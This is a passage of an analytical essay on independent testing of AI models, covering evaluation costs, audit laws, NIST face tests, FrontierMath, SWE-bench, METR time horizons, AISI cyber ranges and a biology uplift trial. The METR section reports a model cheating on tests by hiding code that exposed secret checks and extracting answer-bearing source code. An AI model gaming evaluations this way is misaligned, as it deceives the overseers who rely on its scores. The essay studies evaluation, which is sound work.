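3. Developers publish their scores on release day, and outside results come later, when fewer people are paying attention.
4. Researchers earn little credit for repeating a test that someone else has already run.
5. Nothing obliges a developer to submit an ordinary capability claim to an outside check.

Some of these hold much better than others.

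### Why nobody wants to pay

Suppose a test costs $20,000 and saves each of 1,000 businesses $100 by helping it avoid a poor model. The total benefit is $100,000, but no business would spend $20,000 to save $100. Each would rather wait for another to pay and then read the result for free. Economists call a result like this a public good.

Testers can fund their work by keeping part of it for paying customers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that private firms such as Artificial Analysis have the money to test many new models, but that they hide some of their data, including what the tests cost, or make it hard to get. Testers can also look for one customer with enough at stake to pay for a test, such as a bank about to sign a large contract. But the bank has no reason to publish the result, so the next bank pays for the same test again.

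Independent testing is most common in fields with a single large payer, which fits the premise that outside tests depend on someone paying for them. Even a test that costs $50 to run needs an engineer to set it up, and someone has to pay the engineer.

### What a test costs

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025: GPQA Diamond, a set of mathematics competition questions, and SWE-bench Verified. The cost of testing the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. At those rates, a $10 test would cost between $90 and $3,240 two years later. However, the estimate is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Across all models, the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat, although it reached thousands of dollars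 for some models.

Over the same period, the cost of reaching any given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Outside testers benefit from only part of this drop, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing proprietary model, and much of the saving comes from newer models that match the old one's score for less. Someone checking a claim about last year's model will therefore pay roughly last year's price.

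Simple tests are still very cheap. Among the models with the best score for their price, the median cost of one run through GPQA Diamond was 8 cents. At that rate, the 16 runs that Epoch AI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $1.28, so the price of computing can't explain why nobody repeats such a test.

Long agentic tests can be expensive. Running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,098 with ARC Prize's standard harness. FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved mathematics problems, limits spending to $300 per problem, so a full run should cost at most $20,400. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports spending roughly $20,000 on the benchmark run for a pre-release version of Astra and over $220,000 in total, mostly on extra attempts that don't count towards the score.

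Even that figure is probably too low. A developer that tests its own model knows its prices, but OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, so Epoch's harness used those of an older model that cost about half as much. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that attempts which appeared to stop at $300 actually cost $545–572, which would put the whole run at about $37,000. They corrected the score by excluding a solution that cost $405, but the model had worked throughout with the wrong figure for its remaining budget.

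Marking by experts adds another cost. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that gave ten mathematics problems to four AI systems. Thirty referees marked the 39 submissions, with two or three for each, and the organisers would have to repeat this work for every new system. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by accepting only proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step, but accounting and translation have no equivalent.

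If developers have reported about 4,170 scores, repeating them all at an average of $1,000 each would cost about $4.2 million. That average is more than enough for question-and-answer tests but too low for the longest agentic ones. If an engineer also needs two weeks to set up each of the 231 benchmarks that developers used in 2025, that adds about ten years of work, or perhaps another $2 million. Both figures are guesses and leave out expert marking. But even five times their total, about $31 million, is less than Epoch AI has received from a single donor since 2022. Enough money exists, so rising costs explain only why outsiders skip the most elaborate tests.

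### Late results and small rewards

In 2025, the developers that Baack and colleagues studied together released a model about every two and a half days, so an outsider who takes a month to check one will publish after about a dozen others have appeared. A late check loses much of its publicity because journalists have moved on, but it keeps more of its practical value, since a company choosing software six months after the launch can still use the result. Early access would solve the problem, as it did for Epoch with Astra, but the developer decides who gets it.

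It is hard to test whether researchers avoid repeating old tests, because there is no record of studies that were never run. They plausibly have an incentive to do so, since journals and conferences prefer new findings to confirmation that a company's score was right. A rerun that contradicts the company gets far more attention, as Epoch's test of o3 did. If researchers publish mainly the surprising reruns, the academic record will make developers look less accurate than they are. Organisations that routinely test every major model largely avoid this bias.

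Outside tests bring little reward, and their cost discourages them further. Gundlach and colleagues mention a team that spent $5,000 to test GPT-4 on long documents. That is a small sum for a developer, but few doctoral students could spend it on each of ten models to confirm the developers' claims.

### What the law requires

The strictest American requirement is in Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The audits begin in 2028. California's and New York's laws on such models contain no similar requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes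 Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that such laws cover effectively every major developer in the world, because they have users in these states.

The auditor examines how the company manages risk. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, which describes the bill before it became law, says that auditors must judge whether the company follows its own published safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the framework concerns catastrophic risks, so a developer that advertises a model as good at accounting would not have to show the auditor evidence for that claim. The audit could still involve capability indirectly. If a company promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model passes a certain hacking test, the auditor would presumably need to check that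 the company ran the test.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so these would be second-party assessments in the stricter sense, whatever the law calls them. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

In September 2026 California passed two laws on outside evaluators of AI. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, while AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As CIO Dive describes them, neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature, arguing that a register without objective auditing standards would "breed distrust". The criticism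 has some force, since auditors can't apply standards that don't yet exist. But a profession needs members before it can write standards, and the register at least identifies them.

The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect, because the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation. It can do this itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model. It can use this power when a developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the company complies with the Act, or to investigate risks on a very large scale. It can't use the power just to check advertised scores. A separate code of practice asks its signatories for outside evaluations, but only of these large-scale risks and only if they can find qualified assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers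 had not signed.

At the White House in September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that includes external auditors and a board committee, AP reported.

Ordinary capability claims fall under advertising law, which punishes false claims after the fact but doesn't require a test beforehand. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. Such cases are rare, and the law works best against plainly false claims, so a developer that accurately reports the best of several runs faces little legal risk.

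The premise that nothing obliges developers to submit ordinary claims is therefore close to true, and the new laws don't change it.

### Two proposals for outside checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how much an audit rules out. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can catch | Rough cost |
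|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | Safety documents, samples of training and test logs, staff in several departments | Cherry-picked results, careless practice | $1 million or more |
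| 3, high | Several years | Everything, including the model's inner workings | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections, with several audit teams | Deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 for all the most advanced developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. It describes level 3 as at least very difficult at present and level 4 as infeasible. Auditors would examine the whole company, because an audit of one product can miss a riskier internal model or a change in settings the following week.

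The audits cover safety and security claims, so most advertised scores would fall outside them. But one method from level 2 would transfer easily to those scores. Auditors rerun a sample of the company's internal tests to check that it ran them as described. Suppose a developer publishes 200 scores and has inflated 20 of them. An outsider who reruns 20 of the tests at random has an 89% chance of including at least one with an inflated score, at a tenth of the cost of repeating them all. The developer can't know in advance which scores will be checked, so it has reason to be careful with every one.

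Under a May 2026 proposal for ordinary benchmark scores, developers would give specialist non-profits a model at least a week before launch and say which benchmarks they want run. The non-profits would run them by a standard method and publish the results on launch day, along with a second score from the developer's preferred harness if it asked for one. Companies, governments and donors would fund the non-profits, but no company would sit on their boards. One argument for the proposal is that developers keep changing their methods. Anthropic, for example, averaged SWE-bench Verified over 5 attempts for one model, 25 for the next and then 5 again.

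The plan would settle the harness, the timing and the publication of bad results, but it leaves the choice of benchmarks to the developer, who could ask only for those that suit the model. A short list of compulsory benchmarks for each field would reduce this problem. The outside testers would also need to confirm that they tested the same model customers get, which is technically hard.

The plan doesn't require developers to take part. Its supporters hope that once one company joins, the others will look evasive if they stay out. That could work, but a company whose model looks best under its own methods has good reason to wait. Large buyers could add pressure by refusing to sign contracts without outside scores. Governments buy software too, so they could do this without passing a law.

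### Cars and company accounts

Supporters of outside testing point to Euro NCAP, a European programme that has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers now take part because good ratings sell cars.

A car, unlike an AI model, doesn't change after the test unless somebody modifies it. Drivers also broadly agree on what a good crash result is, while there is no such agreement on what good legal or office work is. But carmakers can also design for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States added a frontal crash in which only the outer edge of the car hits a barrier. Three of the first 11 midsize luxury cars it tested this way earned one of the top two grades. Manufacturers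 had built their cars for the older tests, which did not reveal this weakness.

Financial audits, by contrast, are compulsory for companies listed on a stock exchange. The auditor samples the company's records and checks that the published figures follow agreed rules, without producing a separate set of accounts. An AI auditor could do the same with test logs. But AI developers have no detailed rules about what counts as a score, whereas accountants have them for revenue. Until such rules exist, an auditor could confirm only that a company had followed its own procedure. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns of an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud but auditors promise much less.

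### Objections to compulsory testing

An auditor that depends on the client's fees may go easy on the client. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the payment alone, but it suggests that the problem is large and that the design of the system can reduce it.

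*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several other sources of money, including insurers, an industry levy and a regulator-run fund, and recommends more research before anyone picks one. Insurers look promising for safety audits because they lose money if the auditor misjudges a risk. They have little stake in whether a model translates Polish well, so a levy seems a better fit for tests of ordinary capabilities.

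Another objection is that audits take too long. The developers that Baack and colleagues studied each released about one model a month, so an audit that takes several months would never catch up. Baack and colleagues propose checking slow-moving things such as company procedures once or twice a year, major releases as they happen, and day-to-day changes automatically. A week before launch may be enough to get benchmark scores if the tests are ready and nothing breaks. Outside testers often need longer with an unfamiliar model, so some of their first results would be wrong and they would have to correct them in public.

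Audits also take a larger share of revenue from small companies. A $300,000 audit is 0.06% of a year's revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, and 15% for one with sales of $2 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that some small firms might decide not to launch a product. Illinois avoids this by exempting companies below a revenue threshold, but that leaves their customers without protection. Small developers have less need of an exemption for ordinary test scores, since an outside organisation can repeat their result on a test like GPQA for a few dollars without charging them.

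## Face recognition, puzzles, mathematics and software

Outsiders have scored hundreds of models on multiple-choice exams but do far less to check how well the same models translate, because a script can mark an exam but somebody has to read a translation. Neither restricted access nor a shortage of money explains the difference. Anyone with an account can give a model either kind of task.

If ten models each answer 200 tasks and two experts each spend 15 minutes on every answer, the marking takes 1,000 hours, and each new model adds another 100. A script does the same work with almost no human labour, however many models are tested. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly about law, makes this argument. Software can be marked this way with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code does what it should. Testers who must rely on human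 markers can cover fewer systems and repeat their tests less often.

If marking answers is a main obstacle to outside testing, it should be strongest in fields where answers are easiest to check, such as face recognition, puzzles, mathematics and software.

### How the US government tests face recognition

Face recognition software scores how alike the faces in two photographs are and treats them as the same person if the score is above a set threshold. It can match two different people, which is a false match, or fail to match two photographs of the same person, which is a false non-match. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches, so a buyer learns very little from a vendor that quotes only one of the two error rates.

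According to Guha and colleagues, NIST has tested face recognition software since 1994, first as prototypes and later as commercial products. In 2023 NIST divided the programme in two, and the part that deals with identity became the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, the instructions for a related test on video, requires a developer to sign an agreement, wrap its software in a standard interface that NIST publishes and run it through a validation program, which builds the submission. The developer then encrypts the submission and sends NIST a download link. NIST runs the software on photographs that the developer never sees. Because NIST knows which photographs show the same person, it can score the software by counting its right and wrong answers.

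NIST holds both the face recognition software and the test photographs, so no photograph needs to leave NIST. Testers of language models, by contrast, often have to send their questions to the developer's servers.

The test has to be very large because the errors are rare. Suppose a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. To estimate that rate to within about 10%, NIST would need to see roughly 100 false matches, which takes 100 million comparisons. About 14,000 photographs of different people yield that many pairs, but NIST would need more because pairs that share a photograph aren't independent. It would need more still to measure error rates separately by sex, age or origin. For a 2019 study of how error rates differ between such groups, NIST ran nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people.

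In the main test, algorithms compare pairs of photographs in six scenarios, which include visa photographs, police mugshots, border crossings and kiosks. By January 2025, its summary table listed 451 algorithms, one per developer, according to Neurotechnology, a vendor. The March 2026 edition included the first entries from two companies and new ones from half a dozen returning developers, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The leaders had barely changed since January, apart from a strong new algorithm from the American company ROC.

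Vendors take part because entry is free and a good result sells software. Neurotechnology has a page about its own results, and Biometric Update has run headlines on ROC's claim to be the best American developer, Idemia's strong results on mugshots and Keyless's high mark in "a key category". Because there are six scenarios and several ways to rank the entrants, many companies can come first in some category. The results for the scenario closest to a buyer's own use are a better guide than the press releases.

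The rules limit what a developer can do about a poor result. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), written for the track in which software searches a whole database for a face, bars anonymous entry and commits NIST to publishing results under the developer's name. A developer may submit one algorithm every four months to most tracks, so it gains little by entering multiple versions and advertising the luckiest. Meta, by contrast, tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4.

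The test's main weakness is that it is voluntary. A vendor can stay out, or can submit an algorithm slightly different from the one in its product. NIST also tests only the algorithm, while results at a border post also depend on the cameras, the lighting and the officer who decides what to do after a failed match. The whole field relies on one agency. NIST has already had to pause its face tests once for a system upgrade, and Guha and colleagues write that recent government cuts have weakened its ability to evaluate AI.

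### Puzzles and problems with one answer

Like the face test, ARC Prize's puzzles and games are secret and easy to mark, since a model either wins a game or doesn't. ARC Prize publishes some tasks for practice, but to verify a score, it runs the model itself on a hidden set. It calls this set "semi-private" because commercial models run on their developers' servers, so each test sends the tasks there. It keeps another set fully private for a competition in which entrants submit programs that run without an internet connection.

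People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, so it has a clear human baseline. But that baseline covers unfamiliar games, not the work people do in their jobs.

The first version of ARC-AGI appeared in 2019 and lasted about six years. By July 2026 ARC Prize had verified scores of 97.5% and 98% for two models. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, less than six months after the test came out, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and almost 100% with a different one, so whether models have saturated the test depends on the harness.

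FrontierMath uses a different method to make very hard problems easy to mark. A proof can run to many pages and needs an expert reader, so Epoch asks for problems whose answer is a definite number or other mathematical object. A script can check such an answer in moments, and a model is unlikely to guess it, though finding it may take a mathematician days.

Because most FrontierMath problems are secret, readers cannot check most of the marking. Epoch AI publishes models' marked answers for most of the tests it runs, behind a barrier that keeps out bots that gather training text, but for FrontierMath it publishes them for only ten public problems.

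In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the errors may have been slight, but if an answer key is wrong, the grading script marks correct answers as mistakes, and nobody who sees only the final score can notice. An outside group found doubtful answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a public test, by reading the questions. Almost nobody except Epoch, the contributors and OpenAI, which owns most of the problems, could have checked FrontierMath this way.

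Grading scripts can also score a model too low because of how it formats its answers. On GPQA Diamond, where random guessing scores 25% on average, the model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs. Epoch explains that a model gets no mark for an answer that isn't in the required form, so some of the models that scored below the guessing rate could presumably answer more questions than their scores indicate.

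Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in the corrected version, then solved the last one that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The face test has stayed useful for decades longer, partly because it is larger. On 43 problems, one mistake lowers the score by 2.3 points, so it is hard to distinguish a model with a 1% error rate from one with a 0.1% error rate. The face test uses millions of photographs, which is enough to tell them apart.

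### Unit tests and their errors

Most of the SWE-bench Verified scores that developers advertise come from their own runs. A task counts as solved if the model's code passes all of the task's automatic tests. Some of these tests failed before the original human fix and passed after it, while others should pass both before and after.

The checks can reject good work. In 2024, programmers screened the tasks for OpenAI to remove faulty ones, but the company later found serious faults in about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026, about 18 months after introducing it, because of these faults and signs of contamination.

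The checks can also accept bad work. Software maintainers rejected half of the code they reviewed that had passed, either for poor quality or for breaking a project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If that proportion applied to a model with a score of 80%, it would have produced acceptable repairs for about 40% of the tasks. The rejection rate is a second-hand figure from a short summary, and maintainers also send back plenty of code by human programmers, often with a request for changes. Still, a pass on SWE-bench shows only that the code works as far as the checks test it, and maintainers require more than that from a new contributor.

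### METR's time horizons

METR tries to connect software tests to work by having skilled people do each task and recording how long the successful ones take. According to the blog emptysqua.re, people earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. Models then try the same tasks with no time limit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Readers often misread it as the time the model itself takes.

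Few tasks are exactly as long as a model's horizon, so METR fits a curve to all the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. In one simple form of the curve, if p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and h is the model's 50% horizon, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

where b shows how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Suppose h is eight hours and b is 0.6. The model would then complete 86% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be only 1.6 hours. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it should look at the 80% figure.

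METR first estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, but its later measurements suggest a doubling time closer to four months. The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) explained that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as AI models approached the limit of what the tasks could measure.

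Outsiders have been able to rerun METR's analysis because it publishes much of its data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The blogger could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger programmers to the harder tasks, which would also affect the doubling time.

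Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that time horizons can double at a steady rate even if AI progress is uneven.

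### One model, three horizons

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same set of attempts. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that a task forbids. In some attempts Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret checks, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

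| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | Not given |

A small invented example helps explain the spread. Suppose a model tries eight tasks that each take a person 12 hours, solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 38% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 60% if they are left out and 75% if they count as successes. With b at 0.6, the formula gives horizons of about 7, 19 and 43 hours.

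Sol's estimates lie even further apart because the suite has few tasks longer than a working day. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks. Counting those attempts as successes can make a model look almost as good at the longest tasks as at the shorter ones. The fitted curve is then nearly flat and may cross 50% at a task length far beyond any that METR set. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

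METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes the most sense for a customer who asked for working software and didn't get it. But it may understate what a model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success would be right only if the model could use the same shortcuts in real work. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated would be right only if it cheated as often on tasks it could solve as on those it couldn't, and there's little reason to believe that. METR adds that the wording of its instructions may have affected how often Sol cheated.

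METR did not treat any of the numbers as a robust measurement. Because its own test had broken down, it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, by the strictest figure, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

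OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's account, which makes the test second-party under the stricter definition. METR says it changed no conclusions or tone as a result, and that it understood the review to cover only confidential material. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

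### From the test to the job

The table applies the six conditions for a strong assessment to the five tests.

| Condition | NIST's face test | ARC-AGI-3 | FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified | METR's time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders write and run it | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Epoch's runs | Developers run most advertised scores | Yes |
| Questions held out | Yes | Mostly | From everyone but OpenAI | No | Partly |
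| Covers reluctant developers | No, but hundreds take part | Yes, once a model is on sale | Yes, once a model is on sale | Yes, once a model is on sale | Some leading models |
| Bad results published | Yes, with names | Yes | Yes | Only by outside testers | Yes, with some developer review |
| Repeated and renewed | Since 1994 | New versions | Corrected, hardest tier now saturated | Repeated, but outdated | Longer tasks added |
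| Human baseline or link to work | Photographs from real uses | Human baseline only | Weak | Real repairs, without code review | Human times, often estimated |

Face recognition comes closest to meeting the standard, falling short only because developers can choose not to take part. SWE-bench Verified does worst, although its marking is as automatic as any other test's. Automatic marking makes a test easy to repeat, so outsiders can cover many models and dispute scores publicly, but it doesn't ensure that the questions stay secret or that the answer key is correct.

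The hardest condition for the software tests to meet is a link to real work, and companies' own records suggest how much it matters. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of two- to four-hour research tasks that AI agents completed at the company rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. In June, by METR's strictest count, Sol could already complete half of the tasks that take 11.3 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates the length of real task that AI can complete 80% of the time. After adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he puts it at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

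These comparisons are rough. The companies produced their own figures, and no outsider has timed people on the underlying tasks. The benchmark estimates that Naam uses are partly extrapolated from a general index of AI ability. The human baselines also differ. METR timed skilled programmers who didn't know the particular code, and a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster. A horizon of ten hours on METR's scale could therefore be one hour for the person who normally does the job. That would explain a good part of the gap, but not all of a 33-fold difference.

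Naam explains the rest by saying that benchmark makers favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, and so leave out messy ones. I think this is broadly right.

OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is consistent with this. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

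The checkable tasks that attract outside testers are also easier to train on, because reinforcement learning is simplest when a script can recognise a successful attempt. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures had sped up since 2024, but cautioned that it may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Anyone who judges AI only by independent evidence will therefore see mostly the fields in which it has improved fastest, and will probably expect too much of it in others.

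METR has begun to test work that is harder to check. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some have no fixed answer. In one task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations of AI. No script could mark the designs, so METR's researchers did, and they found none of them useful.

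## Cyberattack, biology and persuasion tests

A bank will pay for a finance test, but no customer has a similar reason to find out whether a model can break into other people's computers. Governments have to protect the potential victims, who may never have used the model, so they pay for tests that the market would not. Developers may also prefer low scores on these tests, which gives governments another reason to want independent results.

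In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also gives a practical reason for tracking hacking ability, which is to help governments prepare. AISI says it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice to businesses.

### A simulated attack on a company

AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The testers tell the model to attack, give it access to the network and allow it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that an Anthropic model was the first to finish.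 A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates industrial equipment as well as office computers.

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Average steps (of 32) | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not given | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |

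Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model finishes three of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 11% and 60%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least three completions about 26% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, is better evidence that it was stronger.

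The two versions' shared name caused confusion. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs, citing their scores of 2 out of 10 and 3 out of 10. Later that month AISI published the newer version's results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some comparisons had used the earlier version, which was close to GPT-5.5. It adds that many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, which hid the newer version's lead.

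The range is easier to attack than a real company's network because it has no defenders and a model faces no penalty for setting off a security alert. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in, but that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. Failure is also hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer part of Cooling Tower, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

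AISI also has a set of shorter hacking tasks, which it uses to estimate time horizons much as METR does. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend, but the set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Experts had attempted few of those long tasks, so most of the task lengths are estimates. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task partly because, without the limit, they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

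Few outsiders could have tested Mythos Preview as AISI did. AISI tested the restricted model within days of its announcement, received a newer version from the developer a few weeks later, and compared both with a rival's model on the same private network. Ten attempts at the range can use a billion tokens. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account could have bought that many tokens for a model on sale, but could not have bought access to Mythos Preview.

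### A trial with 153 novices

In cyber tests, a program can check whether the attack succeeded. Biology is harder to test because a model that knows a lot about viruses is dangerous mainly if it helps someone do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested for such help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks of daily four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks. The tasks used non-pathogenic materials and together modelled the production of a virus.

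The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and 76 people to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI models completed them (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%).

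The models may still have helped a little. On one of the three central tasks, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

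The trial was too small to detect moderate help. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is still good evidence against those models having a dramatic effect when untrained people use them.

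Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. A developer releasing one model a month would have released about eight more in that time. Nobody can shorten the eight weeks of laboratory work, and a new trial also needs ethics approval, a laboratory and another 150 volunteers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do, since both the models and people's skill at using them are changing.

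One of the trial's three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, which had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with design and operations, and developers would welcome the finding. But the funders had little opportunity to bias the result. They had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial started and wrote their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

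### Expert scores and missing details

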